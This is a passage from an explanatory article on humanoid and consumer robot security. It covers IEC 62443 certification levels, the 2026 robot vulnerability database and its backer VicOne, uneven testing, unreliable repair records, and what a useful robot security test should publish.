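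Part 4-2 covers the product's own security functions, such as identifying users, limiting what each user may do and detecting altered software. It has four security levels with increasingly strict requirements. Level 1 is meant to stop accidental misuse, and level 2 is meant to stop deliberate attacks by simple means. Level 3 assumes an attacker with specialist skills and moderate resources, and level 4 assumes one with extensive resources. Laflamme, who spent about three months on the G1 EDU, probably fits level 3, so a level 1 certificate would be weak evidence that a robot could withstand an attack like his.

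| Standard | What the assessor examines | Likely to reveal a key shared by every robot? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How the company manages information security | Very unlikely |
| IEC 62443, part 4-1 | How the company develops products | Possibly, if the design records describe the keys |
| IEC 62443, part 4-2 | The product's security functions | More likely, depending on the level and the depth of the tests |

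Even part 4-2 leaves gaps. An assessor who confirmed only that a G1 encrypted its Bluetooth messages and required a login could have approved the design that UniPwn exploited, because it did both. The assessment may also exclude the maker's cloud, where Unitree left out the ownership check. The series is for industrial systems, so it suits a warehouse robot such as Digit better than a home robot such as NEO.

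### The 2026 database

Certificates record what a maker has done to prevent flaws, while public databases list those found anyway. The Robotic Hacking Community launched its database on 2 December 2026 with help from VicOne, a robot and car security company. The first analysis uses data up to 16 November. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports totals from this analysis but does not explain how the community chose the records or confirmed repairs.

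| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All records: attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robots only: attack possible over a network without a login or any action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robots only: confirmed repair | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robots only: possible serious physical effects | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Fewer than a quarter of the records are specific to robots, so the figure of 897 mostly covers drones and AI software. The 167 robot records are more relevant to owners, but they probably exclude Bluetooth attacks, which security ratings usually class as "nearby" rather than "network". The share of robot flaws that a stranger can use without logging in may therefore be higher than 65.5%. The figure of 81 is based on the community's own judgement of what could happen, and the community stresses that these are not proven attacks.

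The totals also depend heavily on what the compiler includes. In July 2026 VicOne counted "more than 20" public incidents and disclosures involving AI-driven machines over 18 months. Five months later, the database it helped to build had 1,134 records. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) describes an older catalogue that began with more than 280 flaws, more than the new one lists for robots. The lower number doesn't mean robots have become safer, because the older catalogue also accepted weaknesses. The paper distinguishes these from vulnerabilities, which it defines as mistakes that an attacker can use directly.

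One record also does not always correspond to one mistake in one robot. UniPwn has four CVE numbers. An entry in the GCVE catalogue describes a flaw that researchers confirmed on two models of MiR's mobile factory robots, and the maker said it might affect three others. Radical Notion's *uvd-robots uvd robots Vulnerabilities*, a page that collects such entries automatically, lists seven flaws under a different maker, UVD Robots. Some of them appear to be the same flaws that researchers had reported in MiR's robots.

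### Why a short record may mean few tests

Researchers have to get a robot before they can report its flaws. Laflamme and Ruikai pooled their money for a Unitree Go2, bought a $400 controller for it, and spent seven days working on it in Ruikai's home. They could not have done this with Boston Dynamics' Atlas, which is not yet on general sale. VicOne's exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2026 used simulated versions of Reachy Mini Lite and LeKiwi, which are much smaller and cheaper than a full-sized humanoid.

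Uneven testing skews any comparison between makers based on public records. Suppose one maker's affordable robot has 40 flaws and researchers find ten, while another's expensive robot has 80 and researchers find one. The first robot then looks worse on the public record, although the second has twice as many flaws. A maker that invites reports and publishes repairs will also have a longer record than one that discourages testing.

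The number of known flaws also rises when searching gets easier, even if software gets no worse. The US National Vulnerability Database published more than 17,000 new flaws a month in October and November 2026, about four times the monthly average for 2025, according to IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't*. IPinfo reports that AI has made attackers faster at finding flaws, and that Google's Project Zero team now finds several a week in software where it used to find a few a year.

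AI is also making robots easier to test. In *Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used an AI agent to examine a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner. The agent received only each product's name and access to the robot, according to IOActive, one of whose researchers worked on the paper. IOActive concludes that the need for specialist knowledge no longer protects robots. Both IOActive and Alias Robotics, which built the agent, sell security services, so they benefit from this conclusion. If it is right, which robots get tested will increasingly depend on their price and their makers' attitude to outsiders.

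A count of flaws is also a poor guide to which products criminals attack. TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'* describes the security firm Securin's study of water equipment. Rockwell Automation had 58 official warnings about its water-related products, and Unitronics had two. Yet attackers compromised at least 75 Unitronics controllers between November 2023 and January 2024, mainly because the devices had default passwords or none. A catalogue of robot flaws would similarly omit an owner's weak password or a remote operator's stolen login.

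### VicOne's interest

VicOne is a subsidiary of the security company Trend Micro. According to a VicOne press release, it sells Radeis, which looks for security risks in a robot before delivery, and Rthena, which monitors robots in use. Its website also advertises help for makers collecting evidence for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A database full of unrepaired robot flaws helps VicOne sell these products and services.

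The company is also more closely tied to the database than the word "help" suggests. CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity*, a listing on a hacking-contest site, describes the community's event as organised by "the researchers behind VicOne LAB R7", the company's research group. The database appeared on the opening day of a robot trade fair in Osaka, where VicOne planned to demonstrate attacks and present its products, according to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026*. VicOne can probably also issue CVE numbers for robot flaws, since its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* refers to its scope for doing so, and it could therefore add to the public records counted in the database.

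The figures may still be accurate, and a researcher with no stake in the result could check them by recounting the flaws, because the database is open and collects flaws that are already public. A recount should start with the 81 flaws with possible serious physical effects and the 127 with a confirmed repair, since those figures depend most on judgement.

### Repairs that owners may not have

The database lists confirmed repairs for about half of the robot flaws, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. Makers may have repaired some of the other 128 robot flaws without saying which firmware version contains the fix, as happened at first with the G1 EDU. Part of the difference may also come from better record-keeping for AI software, since much of it is open source and anyone can look up the change that repaired a flaw.

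Official records sometimes give the wrong version number for a fix. In September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA told owners of two Eufy robot vacuums to install version 1.6.4 or later. It corrected this on 27 October to 1.4.6 for the Omni C20 and 3.1.36 for the Omni X10 Pro, according to 日本時事新聞's *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正* (2026). An X10 Pro running version 3.1.20, for instance, would have met the original advice and still had the flaw.

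A correct record shows that a repair exists, but not whether owners have installed it. IPinfo measured how quickly 87,865 websites installed a repair for a serious flaw in PHP, a common web programming language. Where the hosting company handled updates, 95.6% of sites had the repair within two days. On cloud servers where each owner handled updates, 12.5% had it after two days and 22.7% after two weeks. Robots may differ from websites, but the result supports making repairs in the maker's own cloud, as with Unitree's ownership check.

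### What a useful test would publish

A recent test of a refrigeration controller is a good model for testing humanoid robots. Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, examined the Danfoss AK-SM800A, which controls fridges and freezers in shops. Mynavi News' *冷蔵・冷凍設備の制御装置に6件の脆弱性、認証なしで乗っ取りの恐れ* (2026) reports that the researchers found six flaws in one hour, without using AI, in firmware 5.3.2, the newest version when they began. Any of the six could let a stranger take over the device without logging in. Midnight Blue reported that the next version, 5.4.0, did not fix them, and withheld the technical details that would help an attacker.

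A test of a humanoid robot should give the versions of the robot's hardware, firmware and phone app. It should also give the dates on which the testers used the maker's cloud, because the maker can change the cloud without telling anyone. For the flaws Laflamme reported in the G1 EDU, Хакер gives the hardware revision, V1.0, and the firmware version, so owners can check whether their robots are at risk.

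Readers need to know whether the testers started with the access of a passer-by, a customer with an account or an engineer with the source code, because a robot that resists a passer-by may still obey someone with a free account. The testers should have at least two robots and two accounts so they can check whether one customer can reach another's robot. They should also test the emergency stop after giving themselves root access to the main computer.

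**Time.** If a skilled tester finds one flaw in every T hours on average, and flaws turn up at random, the chance of finding none in t hours is:

P(none) = e^(−t/T)

If T is 40 hours, a tester who works for eight hours has an 82% chance of finding nothing, so a clean result is weak evidence. After 400 hours the chance is about one in 22,000, and a clean result would be strong evidence that the robot has fewer flaws than a T of 40 hours implies. The formula is a simplification, since the easiest flaws usually turn up first, but it shows why a report of "no flaws found" is almost meaningless unless it includes the number of hours spent testing.

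The report should list failed attacks as well as successful ones. Mayoral-Vilches's failed attempts to break the inner layer of Unitree's file encryption are among the few pieces of outside evidence that any defence on a humanoid robot held up.

After the maker releases a fix, the same testers should repeat their attacks, and try variations of them, on the version that customers receive. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, announced that Danfoss's version 5.4.0 was unaffected, then withdrew that statement the same day.

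| Product | Version | Time | Flaws or routes found | Check after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danfoss refrigeration controller | 5.3.2 | One hour | Six flaws | Version 5.4.0 still vulnerable |
| Unitree Go2 | 1.1.7 and 1.1.11 | Seven days | Two flaws | None reported for the released repair |
| Unitree G1 EDU | 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 | About three months | Two routes to root access | Cloud repair checked, firmware not |

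A maker could pay for such a test without controlling it by agreeing in advance that the testers will publish their results whatever they find. Two robots at $20,000 each and 400 hours of work at, for example, $200 an hour would cost $120,000. That is $12 for each of the 10,000 robots that 1X says customers reserved for NEO's first year.
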